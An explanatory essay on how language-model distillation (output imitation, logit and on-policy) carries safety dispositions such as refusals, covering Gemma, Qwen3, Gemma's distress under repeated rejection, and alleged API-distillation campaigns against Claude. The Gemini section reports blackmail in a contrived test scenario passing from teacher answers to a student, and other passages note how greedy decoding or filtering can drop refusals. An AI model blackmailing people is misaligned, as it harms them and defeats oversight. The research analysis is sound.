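# Copying a Model from Its Outputs or from Its Token Probabilities: Which Safety Dispositions Carry Over

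## What a student sees of its teacher under each method

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already compressed a large group of models into a single small one before *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its present name and form, with experiments on handwritten digits and speech recognition. The technique is now standard for language models. Companies use it to make small models from their large ones, and outside developers use a version of it when they send prompts to someone else's model through an API and train their own model on the answers.

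Most people who copy a model want its skills, but the teacher's developer has normally also trained it to refuse some requests, and perhaps to avoid causing harm even when that makes a task harder. A stable tendency of this kind, visible across many prompts, is a disposition. Whether a student picks one up depends partly on how much information about the teacher it gets in training. The owner can see the probabilities behind every word the teacher writes, while a follower (an outside developer who sees only what the API returns) usually gets only the words.

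### From logits to text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It picks from a fixed vocabulary, which for Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, has about 150,000 entries by the count in *KL for a KL* (2026). At each step the model takes in the prefix, that is, the prompt plus whatever it has written so far, and computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

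p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, normally 1. A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it out. The program running the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and repeats the process. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token instead.

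A student trained on its teacher's outputs sees only the chosen token at each step, not the probabilities of the other 150,000 or so. Hinton and colleagues thought much of the value lay in those probabilities. An image classifier shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot", and that ratio shows something about how the classifier generalises.

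### Three ways to train the student

In output imitation, the developer sends the teacher a set of prompts, collects the answers, and trains the student to predict them token by token. Write p_S for the student's probabilities, y_t for the t-th token of the answer and c_t for the prefix before it. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

L_text = − Σ_t log p_S(y_t | c_t)

When a student trains on its teacher's outputs, its loss falls as it gives more probability to the exact tokens the teacher wrote. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) introduced this method for machine translation. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's distribution over all possible translations of a sentence, but their number grows exponentially with length. Kim and Rush therefore kept one translation per sentence, roughly the most probable, found by beam search (a procedure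 that extends several promising partial sentences at once). The method worked well even though that translation held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability for one language pair and 2.3% for the other. They mentioned random sampling from the teacher as an alternative, which is closer to what happens when somebody collects chatbot answers.

Logit distillation replaces the single token with the teacher's whole distribution p_T. The usual loss is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only when the two are equal:

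L_logit = Σ_t Σ_v p_T(v | c_t) · log [ p_T(v | c_t) / p_S(v | c_t) ]

Hinton and colleagues wrote their loss as a cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence by a term that depends only on the teacher, so training is the same with either. They also raised the temperature of both models during training so that small probabilities would count for more. The text that supplies the prefixes can come from anywhere, including a fixed collection of web pages. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for translation, uses "soft" for matching distributions and "hard" for training on the teacher's text, which other writers call "black-box".

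On-policy distillation changes who does the writing. The student answers the prompt, and the teacher's probabilities on the student's own text become the training signal. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, gave the loss as

L_on = average over answers y written by the student of Σ_t KL(p_T ‖ p_S at c_t)

treating each answer as fixed once the student has written it. Many later versions reverse the order to KL(p_S ‖ p_T). The forward order punishes a student for neglecting any token the teacher might well use, while the reverse order punishes it for using tokens the teacher finds unlikely. This is no longer a niche method. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, list Qwen3, MiMo, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5 among the model families whose training ends with a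 stage of it.

### Why text and logits agree on average

Text holds every kind of information that logits do, as a short calculation of the gradient shows. The gradient is the list of numbers the training program uses to adjust each of the student's logits at a given prefix.

Start with output imitation, where the teacher happened to write token y. From the softmax formula at temperature 1, log p_S(y) equals z_y minus the log of Σ_u exp(z_u). Differentiating the loss −log p_S(y) with respect to the logit z_v gives

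text gradient: p_S(v) − 1[v = y]

where 1[v = y] is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for all others (the "one-hot vector" of y). Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit of y and lowers every other logit in proportion to the probability the student now gives it.

For logit distillation, the part of the loss that depends on the student is the same expression, −log p_S(y), averaged over all tokens y with the teacher's probabilities as weights. The gradient is therefore the same average of the text gradients:

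logit gradient: Σ_y p_T(y) · ( p_S(v) − 1[v = y] ) = p_S(v) − p_T(v)

When the teacher draws y from its own distribution, the text gradient is noisy but correct on average. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) state in a proposition in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* that training on tokens sampled from the teacher is the Monte Carlo (random-sampling) form of matching its distribution. They also show that the argument extends to whole answers, because when the teacher writes the prefixes, the token-level divergences add up to the divergence between the two models' distributions over complete answers.

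Both methods therefore train toward the same student if they use the same prompts and prefixes and the samples are unlimited, unfiltered and drawn at temperature 1. Enough sampled answers would reveal anything the logits reveal about the teacher's dispositions, including when it refuses.

Experiments on general language ability support the calculation. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) trained 300-million-parameter students from a 3-billion-parameter teacher. At each position they drew tokens at random from the teacher's distribution until they had about 12 different ones, and trained the student on only those. The resulting gradient was within 4 degrees of the gradient from the full distribution. The student reached a prediction loss of 2.75, the same as with the full distribution, while a student trained without a teacher reached 2.81. With only 2.4 distinct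 tokens per position, the loss was 2.77, so the student kept most of the benefit.

*Distillation with Errors* (Zhang and Li, 2026) found much the same with a random gradient that covers at most 16 vocabulary entries per position and is correct on average. Averaged over seven benchmarks, its three student models scored within 0.2 points of full logit distillation. The method saves computing time, but it still computes all the logits first, so it doesn't help anyone who cannot get them.

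### Where practice pulls them apart

A teacher might begin a refusal with probability 0.02 on a borderline prompt, such as a question about which household chemicals give off dangerous fumes. For simplicity, this example assumes that the first token determines whether the teacher refuses.

A follower who collects one answer has a 2% chance of seeing the refusal. With 50 answers to the same prompt, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, and reaching 95% takes roughly 150 answers. If the answers are decoded greedily, the follower never sees it. A developer with the logits sees the 2% probability on every pass.

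The gradients differ in the same way. Suppose the student begins a refusal with probability 0.001 and the teacher with probability 0.02. Each time the student meets the prompt, logit distillation gives the refusal token a gradient of 0.001 − 0.02 = −0.019, which raises its probability slightly. Output imitation gives a gradient of +0.001 in 98 passes out of 100, which lowers the probability, and −0.999 in the other two. The average is again −0.019, but the standard deviation is about 0.14, seven times the size of the average. Hinton and colleagues gave lower variance as a reason to prefer soft targets, and *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) derives the advantage from the law of total variance.

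This noise matters most when there are few relevant prompts, and less than the single prompt suggests when there are many like it. Ten thousand borderline prompts with one answer each would contain about 200 refusals. Because a student generalises from one prompt to the next, it could well learn roughly the right overall rate from these, but it would struggle to learn which prompts the teacher refuses 2% of the time and which 0.1%.

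Decoding settings change the target the student learns from, and more data cannot correct this. Suppose a refusal has a probability of 2% and a single other token has the remaining 98%. Sampling at temperature 0.5 cuts the refusal rate from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 2,400. Top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens up to a chosen share of the total probability, removes the refusal altogether at a cut-off of 0.95. Decoding can also make refusals more frequent. A teacher that refuses 60% of the time will refuse every time under greedy decoding, and a student trained on that text will be stricter than its teacher.

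Filtering has a similar effect. A developer who discards unusable answers trains the student to match the teacher *given that the answer passed the filter*. Greedy decoding and filtering are both ordinary steps. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026) at NVIDIA built a small classifier of financial headlines from reasoning text that the teacher produced in one greedy session, and they discarded the failed generations. That task had no safety stakes, but on borderline prompts the same recipe would lose a 2% refusal at the decoding step, and if the filter counted refusals as failures, it would remove more common ones too. Logit distillation on the same filtered text would keep some of the teacher's tendency to refuse, since its first-token distribution still gives refusal a probability of 0.02 even when the answer that follows is compliant.

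Neither method can teach a student much about situations far from those in its prompts, but logits can teach somewhat more than sampled outputs. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network from a large one on a set of digit images with every 3 removed. The small network still classified 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set correctly, and 98.6% of them after the researchers corrected a single number, its built-in bias against answering "3". It had learned about threes from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. Labels sampled from the teacher would hardly ever have included a "3". Faint refusal probabilities on harmless prompts might similarly teach a language model something about refusing, though a ten-way digit classifier is weak evidence for that.

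The last difference is whose text supplies the prefixes. A student trained on its teacher's answers learns to continue the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. Agarwal and colleagues stress that an early slip can lead the student into text unlike anything in its training, where it makes further errors. For example, a teacher that refuses a request at the outset never writes the first half of a harmful answer, so its text has no examples of stopping partway through one. On-policy distillation can provide such examples, because the teacher's probabilities can be computed for whatever the student has written.

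It has a blind spot of its own, however. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, give the gradient of the reverse KL divergence on the logit of token v as

p_S(v) · [ log( p_S(v) / p_T(v) ) − KL(p_S ‖ p_T) ]

The reverse KL gradient is multiplied by the student's own probability. If the student begins a refusal with probability 0.0001 and the teacher with 0.02, this gradient is about 37 times weaker than the forward KL gradient, even when every logit is available. If the student never starts to refuse, it also doesn't generate the rest of a refusal for the teacher to score.

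Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for text-adventure games in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*. Their teacher and student began as the same model, but the teacher had a record of earlier attempts at the game in its prompt. The student had to learn to play as well without the record. On a scale where 0% is the untrained student and 100% is the model with the record in its prompt, training on the teacher's sampled decisions reached 96.7% in one game and 98.4% in another. On-policy distillation with reverse KL reached 9.1% and 0.4%. They hypothesize that the student rarely tried good moves, so the teacher's probabilities had little chance to reinforce them. The two methods differ in both which model generates the training text and the direction of the divergence, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the gap.

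Studies disagree on whether student-written text helps on ordinary reasoning tasks. Piskorz and colleagues varied the two factors separately and found no consistent benefit from it. The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. Accuracy was 71–73% with forward KL whatever the other settings, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL. Zhao and colleagues found an average gain of 1.8 points from student-written text on mathematics problems when the number of training steps was matched.

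### Levels of access

Which of these methods a developer can use depends on what the teacher's owner lets out.

| Access to the teacher | Training it permits | The 2% refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Output imitation | Shows in about 1 answer in 50 |
| A few top probabilities at each step | Output imitation, plus matching of the leading tokens | Shows if the refusal token ranks high enough |
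| Probability of any token the developer chooses | On-policy distillation, one token at a time | Shows when the student itself begins a refusal, or when the developer asks about that token |
| All logits | Full logit distillation, on anybody's text | Shows on every pass |
| Weights | All of the above, plus matching of internal activations, or pruning the teacher to make the student | Shows on every pass |

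Most developers who copy another developer's model are in the first row. The last two rows apply to developers who own the teacher, such as Google with its small Gemma models, and to anyone who works from a teacher with published weights.

The method in the second row can mislead the student. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, define logit-based distillation as matching the k most probable tokens. This is common practice, but Anshumann and colleagues prove that its simple form is biased. A token outside the top k gets a target of zero, so every training step pushes its probability down. When they kept the 12 most probable tokens rather than 12 random ones, the gradient was 58 degrees off the correct direction and the student's loss rose to 2.87, worse than with no teacher. If a refusal fell just outside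 the top k, the student would learn that the teacher never refuses, which is worse than learning nothing about refusals. Giving the leftover probability to a single "ghost" token that stands for all the missing ones removes much of the damage, but the student still doesn't learn which tokens that probability belongs to.

The third row gives the student little information, but enough for on-policy distillation. The student samples a token, and the developer computes the teacher's probability for that token only. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) notes that this gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the reverse KL divergence at each prefix. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) describes this method as the most commonly used form of on-policy distillation. *OPRD* (2026) sets out an intermediate version that compares the two models on the k tokens the *student* ranks highest.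 This version also leaves out a refusal to which the student assigns a very low probability.

Even owners with access to every logit use these shortcuts because full distributions are expensive to store. Anshumann and colleagues estimate that storing full teacher distributions for a trillion tokens, using Llama 3's vocabulary, would take 128 petabytes. An owner's student may therefore see less of its teacher than the term "logit distillation" suggests.

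Access to the logits is not enough if the two models have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Each model family tends to have its own. One might store "cannot" as a single token while another splits it into "can" and "not". The quantity p_S(v) − p_T(v) then has no clear meaning, because token v may exist in only one of the vocabularies, and after the first differing split the two models are no longer at the same position in the sentence. Piskorz and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues chose teachers and students from the same family to avoid this mismatch. Methods for matching across tokenizers exist, but they only approximate the correspondence that a shared vocabulary provides. Training on text avoids the problem because the developer can run the teacher's answer through the student's tokenizer. A follower who wants to train a model from one family on a teacher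 from another therefore has a reason to prefer text even when some probabilities are available.

### Does more signal always transfer more?

Gou and colleagues compared training on sampled tokens with training on full distributions in six of their text-adventure games and found that the two performed about equally well. In both arms, the teacher wrote a decision at each recorded point of a game. One student trained on the tokens of that decision, and the other on the teacher's full distribution at each of those tokens. On the scale described above, the mean gain was 84.2% with sampled tokens and 82.0% with full distributions. The raw game scores were 43.1 with sampled tokens and 43.4 with full distributions. Full distributions were ahead by 14 points in one game and behind by 12 in another. If logits carried the same message as text with less noise, they should never do worse, and one might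 expect them to do clearly better. Gou and colleagues kept the sampled tokens because they take far less memory.

Shao and colleagues report similar evidence. On a set of competition mathematics problems, their smaller student scored 56.5% after logit distillation and 56.3% after training on the teacher's text. Their larger student scored 47.4% after logit distillation and 55.4% after training on the text, both below its starting score of 57.7%. The experiments do not isolate the cause.

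In other comparisons, the fuller signal gave better results. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) reports scores of 84.1 and 60.0 with the whole vocabulary, compared with 82.1 and 57.3 with single tokens. In *DOPD* (2026), results improved from one token to the top few, and again from the top few to all of them. Both papers used on-policy training, where the single token comes from the student and may have little to do with what the teacher would have written, whereas in the games it came from the teacher.

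I would expect the tie in the games from the calculation above.

The teacher's good moves were presumably also its probable ones, so a few thousand sampled decisions showed them many times and the logits had little to add. That would explain the agreement on average. A refusal with a probability of 2% would appear in samples much less often. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), students learned benchmark knowledge from sampled text, but a refusal tied to a hidden trigger transferred strongly only when they learned from the logits.

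## Gemma and other small models distilled by their own developers

A company that distils its own model can train the student on the teacher's full probabilities. Google has published more than most about how it does this, and its Gemma reports describe most of the method. Gemma is Google DeepMind's family of small language models, whose weights anyone can download. It shares much of its technology with Gemini, the company's main commercial family. Google also gave Gemma separate safety training, so Gemma's behaviour on harmful requests is poor evidence about what it learned from the teacher's probabilities.

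### From full distributions to 256 samples

Google trained the largest Gemma 2 model, with 27 billion parameters, by ordinary next-token prediction on 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and science articles. *Gemma 2* (2024) explains that Google instead trained the 2B and 9B models by logit distillation, using a cross-entropy loss to match a larger model's probabilities for every possible next token.

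Google used distillation to get more out of a limited supply of text. It trained the two small models on 2 trillion and 8 trillion tokens, more than 50 times the amount that theory recommends for the computing budget, and expected the richer target to act like more data. In a test with a 2B model trained on 500 billion tokens, distillation from a 7B teacher raised the average score on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7. Unfortunately, Google published no safety scores for the 2B models trained with and without distillation, which differ only in that respect and so would have made a useful comparison.

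Google did not name the 9B model's teacher, but it was probably the 27B Gemma. Google said it chose a 7B teacher for the test to keep a size ratio similar to its "target distillation from 27B to 9B".

Google distilled all four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1B to 27B, and stopped using the teacher's full distribution. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google sampled 256 tokens at each position, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. It set the target for every other token to zero and rescaled the sampled tokens' probabilities to add up to 1. Gemma 3's vocabulary has 262,000 entries, so at most a thousandth of them had nonzero targets at any one position.

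The reason was presumably that full distributions are too large to store and move easily. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) gives the same reason for its top-k cut-off.

The teacher for Gemma 3 is unknown. It was presumably larger than 27B, since the 27B model was a student. Gemma 3 uses the same tokenizer as Gemini 2.0, which would have made a Gemini teacher easy to use but does not show that Google used one.

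Google also used distillation to make compressed versions of Gemma 3, which store each weight with fewer bits. It trained each version for about 5,000 steps to match the uncompressed model's probabilities. The teacher and student are nearly the same network, so dispositions probably carry over better than they do from a large model to a small one.

### What 256 draws capture

Assume that the 256 draws are independent, so that the same token can come up more than once. A token with teacher probability p then goes unseen with probability

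(1 − p)^256

| Teacher's probability | Expected number of draws | Chance of no draw | Average target, if drawn tokens keep their probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.1 | 0.6% | 0.0199 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 7.6% | 0.0092 |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 77% | 0.00023 |
| 0.0001 | 0.026 | 97.5% | 0.0000025 |

If a refusal starts with a token that has a 2% probability, the sampled distribution would therefore include that token on almost every pass. It would miss a token with a 0.1% probability more often than not, but would still include it far more often than a single answer would.

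The last column depends on a detail that Google left unclear. One way to build the target is to give each token its share of the 256 draws. A token with probability 0.001 then gets zero most of the time and about 0.004 when it comes up once, and the average is exactly right. This is the unbiased sampling that Anshumann and colleagues recommend. The other way is to let each drawn token keep the teacher's probability and then rescale. Google's description fits this one better, because shares of the draws already add up to 1 and would need no rescaling. But it is biased against rare tokens. A token with probability 0.001 gets roughly its proper value 23% of the time and zero otherwise, so its average target is less than a quarter of what it should be. (Rescaling raises these averages a little, depending on how much of the distribution the draws cover.)

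The bias could matter for refusals because a refusal can begin in many ways. Suppose the teacher refuses 2% of the time, split evenly over 20 opening tokens with a probability of 0.1% each. The draws would include at least one of these tokens 99.4% of the time, but the biased method would give all 20 together an average target probability of about 0.45% instead of 2%. Training on more text would not correct this.

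Sampling 256 *different* tokens would make such omissions much rarer, and Google's wording also allows that reading. But the figure of 256 comes from Google's description of pre-training, where most of the text is not conversation and there are few points where a model might refuse. Google gives no corresponding number for post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

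### What Google left out about Gemma 4

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers models from 2.3B to 31B parameters and describes both pre-training and post-training as similar to Gemma 3's. The main post-training change it describes is a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The report does not mention distillation, a teacher or sampled logits.

The natural reading is that Google distilled Gemma 4 too. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page describes the models as built from "Gemini 3 research and technology", which would cover a Gemini 3 teacher but would equally cover shared data and code. Several things that matter for dispositions remain unknown:

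- which model was the teacher, if there was one, and whether it had already had safety training;
- whether the number of samples is still 256;
- whether the student learned its reasoning from a teacher's written reasoning, from probabilities, or from reinforcement learning alone;
- whether all five models had the same treatment. Google trained the 12B model "from scratch" on a new architecture, a phrase that in the Gemma 2 report meant "without distillation" but here may only mean that the weights started out random.

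### Where a disposition could enter

Even in the better documented generations, a Gemma model could have picked up a tendency to refuse at several points.

| Stage | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | What it could give the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Google filters out some unsafe text and personal data | Similar filtering | Less knowledge of harmful material, fewer examples of toxic writing |
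| Teacher's probabilities on that text | 2B and 9B models only | All sizes, 256 samples per position | Tendencies of the pre-training teacher |
| Supervised answers | Mostly written by a larger model | Source not given | Refusals and tone that are visible in the text |
| Teacher's probabilities in post-training | On the student's own answers | From a large instruction-tuned teacher | Refusals, including ones too rare to show up in sampled text |
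| Reinforcement learning | Reward model trained on human preferences | Several rewards, including one for less harmful answers | Whatever Google rewards, regardless of the teacher |

The pre-training and post-training teachers may be different kinds of model. Google specifies an instruction-tuned teacher, one already trained to act as an assistant, only for Gemma 3's post-training. If the pre-training teacher was an ordinary text predictor, as the 27B Gemma would have been at that point, it had little refusal policy to pass on, but it could still pass on knowledge. Even though Google filtered the student's training text, a teacher trained on less strictly filtered text could bring back some of what was removed. This is probably a small worry for Gemma 2, because Google filtered the 27B model's training text in the same way.

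Gemma 2's post-training copied from both a model's outputs and a model's token probabilities. Google first ran supervised training on prompts paired with answers, most of them written by a larger model, so this step was largely output imitation. It also ran on-policy distillation, which trains the smaller model to match a teacher's token probabilities on text the smaller model generates. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a reward model about ten times the size of the model being trained, and finally averaged the weights of models from several runs.

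At the supervised stage, Google removed synthetic answers that were unsafe or toxic. It also included answers that hedge or refuse, because these made the models invent fewer facts. Such refusals mean "I don't know" rather than "I won't help with that", but the two kinds may be fairly similar as training examples for a student model.

Google says it post-trained Gemma 3 with an improved form of distillation from a large instruction-tuned teacher, followed by reinforcement learning. It cites Agarwal and colleagues' on-policy method as one precedent but does not explain the improvement. The rewards covered helpfulness, harmlessness, mathematics, code and languages. In both generations, Google used supervised training and human feedback to steer the models away from content its policies prohibit, such as hate speech and instructions for harmful activities.

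### What the safety results can and cannot separate

Google asked human raters to compare Gemma 2's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a held-out set of safety prompts. Counting each tie as half a win, Gemma 2 scored 57.5% for the 2B model, 57.8% for the 9B and 55% for the 27B. The older Gemma 1.1 7B scored 42.8%.

The 27B model was pre-trained without distillation, yet on these measures it improved on Gemma 1.1 nearly as much as the two models pre-trained with it. So pre-training on a teacher's probabilities was not necessary for the improvement. The causes are more likely to be in post-training, which mixed teacher-written answers, teacher probabilities and human feedback. Google describes post-training in the same terms for all three sizes. Google does not make this comparison, and it is weak evidence because the models also differ in size, but nothing in it suggests that pre-training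 on a teacher's probabilities passed on much safety behaviour.

The smallest model did less well on automated tests. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful statements about minority groups, the average toxicity score rose from 29.6 for the smallest Gemma 1.1 to 48.3 for the smallest Gemma 2. The score was nearly the same for the 7B model and its 9B successor (38.8 and 39.3). Distillation or the new data might have contributed to the rise, but the published results do not show which.

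Google gives its conclusions about the later generations with few figures. It reports low rates of policy violation for Gemma 3, and major improvements in every category of content safety for Gemma 4, with few unjustified refusals. The Gemma 4 tests ran without safety filters, so the results describe the behaviour of the models themselves. This matters because anyone who downloads the weights can leave filters out. However, the results don't show which training stage produced the behaviour.

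Google also tested the models for dangerous capabilities. Gemma 2 27B solved 34 of 76 hacking challenges in one suite, where Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 both had little knowledge of biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For Gemma 3, Google relied partly on the rule of thumb that thorough testing of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones. This is reasonable for capabilities, because a small student will rarely be better at hacking than its large teacher. The rule is much less safe for dispositions, because a student can lack its teacher's refusals while keeping enough of its skill to be useful to an attacker, and testing the teacher would not reveal that.

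### Gemini Flash, Llama and Qwen3

Google also distils within the Gemini family. *Gemma 2* notes that it did so for Gemini 1.5. In its Gemini 2.5 report, Google describes distilling models of Flash size and below (Flash is the faster, cheaper line) using only a small part of the teacher's distribution at each position, which is close to the method used for Gemma 3.

Meta made the 1B and 3B models of Llama 3.2 by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means cutting parts out of the network. It then used logits from the 8B and 70B models as training targets to restore performance. A pruned student starts with some of its teacher's weights, so it could inherit a tendency without any distillation. For Llama 4, Meta trained Maverick with a much larger model, Behemoth, as its teacher, using a loss that mixed the teacher's probabilities with the actual next tokens.

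Alibaba's small Qwen3 models are a cleaner test than Gemma of whether post-training dispositions carry over. Alibaba put its largest Qwen3 models through a long post-training process with several rounds of reinforcement learning. The smaller ones mostly skipped this process and trained first on answers written by larger Qwen3 models, then on-policy to match the larger models' logits. If a small Qwen3 model refuses a harmful request, it probably learned to do so from its teacher, whereas a Gemma model might have learned it from Google's reward model. But because the small Qwen3 models trained on both the teacher's text and its logits, the refusal could have come from either.

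### Distress under repeated rejection

Safety training makes it hard to trace where a model's refusals came from, so an unintended quirk might be more informative. For example, both Gemini and Gemma sometimes produce text that reads like a breakdown when a user keeps telling them they are wrong.

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models a mixture of unsolvable number puzzles and ordinary questions, and rejected every answer for up to eight turns. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 10 for expressed frustration. On average, 35% of replies from Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or more, and in the longest conversations the share passed 70%. The share stayed below 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemini 2.5 Flash also spiralled into self-criticism but stayed coherent, while Gemma sometimes broke down into capital letters and rows of emoji.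 Soligo and colleagues leave open whether anything like a feeling lies behind the text.

Rejection seems to contribute more to Gemma's frustration than failure does. In a shorter account of *Gemma Needs Help*, the researchers report that frustration was close to zero when the user answered "OK" instead of "wrong", even on the impossible puzzles.

Gemma might have inherited its tendency to express frustration from a Gemini teacher, or Google might have trained both families on similar data or put both through similar post-training. To find the stage at which the tendency arose, Soligo and colleagues compared tuned models with their base versions, which have had only pre-training. They cut off frustrated Gemma replies early, while they were still neutral, had another model paraphrase the openings, and let each model continue. Tuned Gemma introduced high frustration in 6% of continuations and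 base Gemma in 2%. Tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, never did. The base models of all three families behaved similarly.

Base Gemma had learned from its teacher's probabilities on 14 trillion tokens, yet it was hardly more prone to distress than base models from other companies. This counts against pre-training distillation as the main source of the tendency. The tendency grew in post-training, where Gemma 3 learned from a large instruction-tuned teacher but also went through reinforcement learning. Soligo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two because they had no access to the details of post-training or to intermediate versions of the model.

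In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pre-training combined with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team warned against extending this finding to other model families. If it does hold for Gemma, reinforcement learning is a less likely source of the distress, and the teacher's answers are a more likely one.

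The same Google DeepMind team then tested inheritance directly in *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, which examines three traits of Gemini: negative emotion, date confusion (denying that the year is 2026) and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The researchers used the base version of Gemini 3 Flash and 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training data, keeping the prompts fixed and varying the source of the answers.

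Blackmail and date confusion depended on the teacher. Both persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and faded when they came from OLMo's own data or from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Negative emotion fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's prompts to OLMo's, after which the choice of teacher made little difference. A Gemini base model also showed clearly more negative emotion than an OLMo base model trained on the same data. This is slightly at odds with Soligo and colleagues' study, in which the base models were similar, although the two studies used different models and methods.

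So a teacher's text can pass on some tendencies through fairly ordinary prompts, but distress does not seem to be one of them. The distress could still come from the teacher. A Gemini teacher may write despairing answers only to certain prompts in Google's own collection, and the OLMo prompts may not have included any like them, a possibility Google DeepMind left open. The experiment also used text alone. In on-policy distillation, a student that had started a self-critical sentence would be trained on the teacher's probabilities for the next token, and a teacher with the same habit would make the student more likely to continue. Nobody seems to have tested whether distress transfers that way. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* has a set-up that outsiders could start from, with Gemma 3 27B as the distressed teacher, though it too trains the student on the teacher's answers.

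It is also unclear how far the other two traits extend to Gemma. A commenter on the team's post briefly tested Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 for date confusion and found not much more of it than in a Qwen model of similar size.

Both groups found that removing bad examples from the text was not enough to remove a trait. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on 650 of its own calm answers, and its frustration did not fall. Preference training on 280 pairs of a calm and a frustrated answer cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. In the Gemini experiments, using Gemini's answers only on the role-play prompts, about 5–10% of the total, was enough to produce blackmail. Using OLMo's answers on those prompts and Gemini's on all the others prevented it. Yet when the researchers dropped the role-play prompts from the data, the blackmail rate hardly changed. They suggest that related behaviour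 in the remaining Gemini answers compensated for the missing ones. Gemini's answers to a set of safety prompts that one of the two models had refused raised the blackmail rate even though they made up less than 1% of the data. Google's filtering of unsafe teacher-written answers for Gemma might therefore be less effective than one would hope.

In *Failing to ragebait the new Gemma* (2026), Dhoot and Shah repeated the rejection test on Gemma 4 and found far less frustration than in Gemma 3, though still slightly more than in other models. They then rewrote the first six replies of a conversation to sound frustrated. Gemma 3 continued in the same tone, while Gemma 4 mostly calmed down. They do not know why the two models differ. Google describes the two training recipes as similar, so the method of distillation alone is unlikely to explain the distress. A different teacher, different prompts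 or training aimed at this problem could each account for the change, but Google has not disclosed which of these it changed.

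## Followers who train on API outputs from Claude, GPT and Gemini

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't release the weights of their main models, so followers have to train on what the APIs return. Several Chinese companies have apparently done this on a very large scale since 2024. Most of the evidence comes from the US government and the companies whose models they copied. It covers how much text the followers collected and on what subjects, but hardly anyone has measured how much of the original models' refusal behavior carried over.

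### The accusations and the replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies used resellers that spread requests over many accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

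Google and OpenAI reported similar attacks the same month, and Lawfare notes that one attack on Gemini involved 100,000 queries. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the think tank SCSP, collects these figures and cautions that they are the providers' own allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

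In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI warned American AI developers in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. They also said that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

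The dates in the advisory are slightly inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek used several US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, and DeepSeek had already released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

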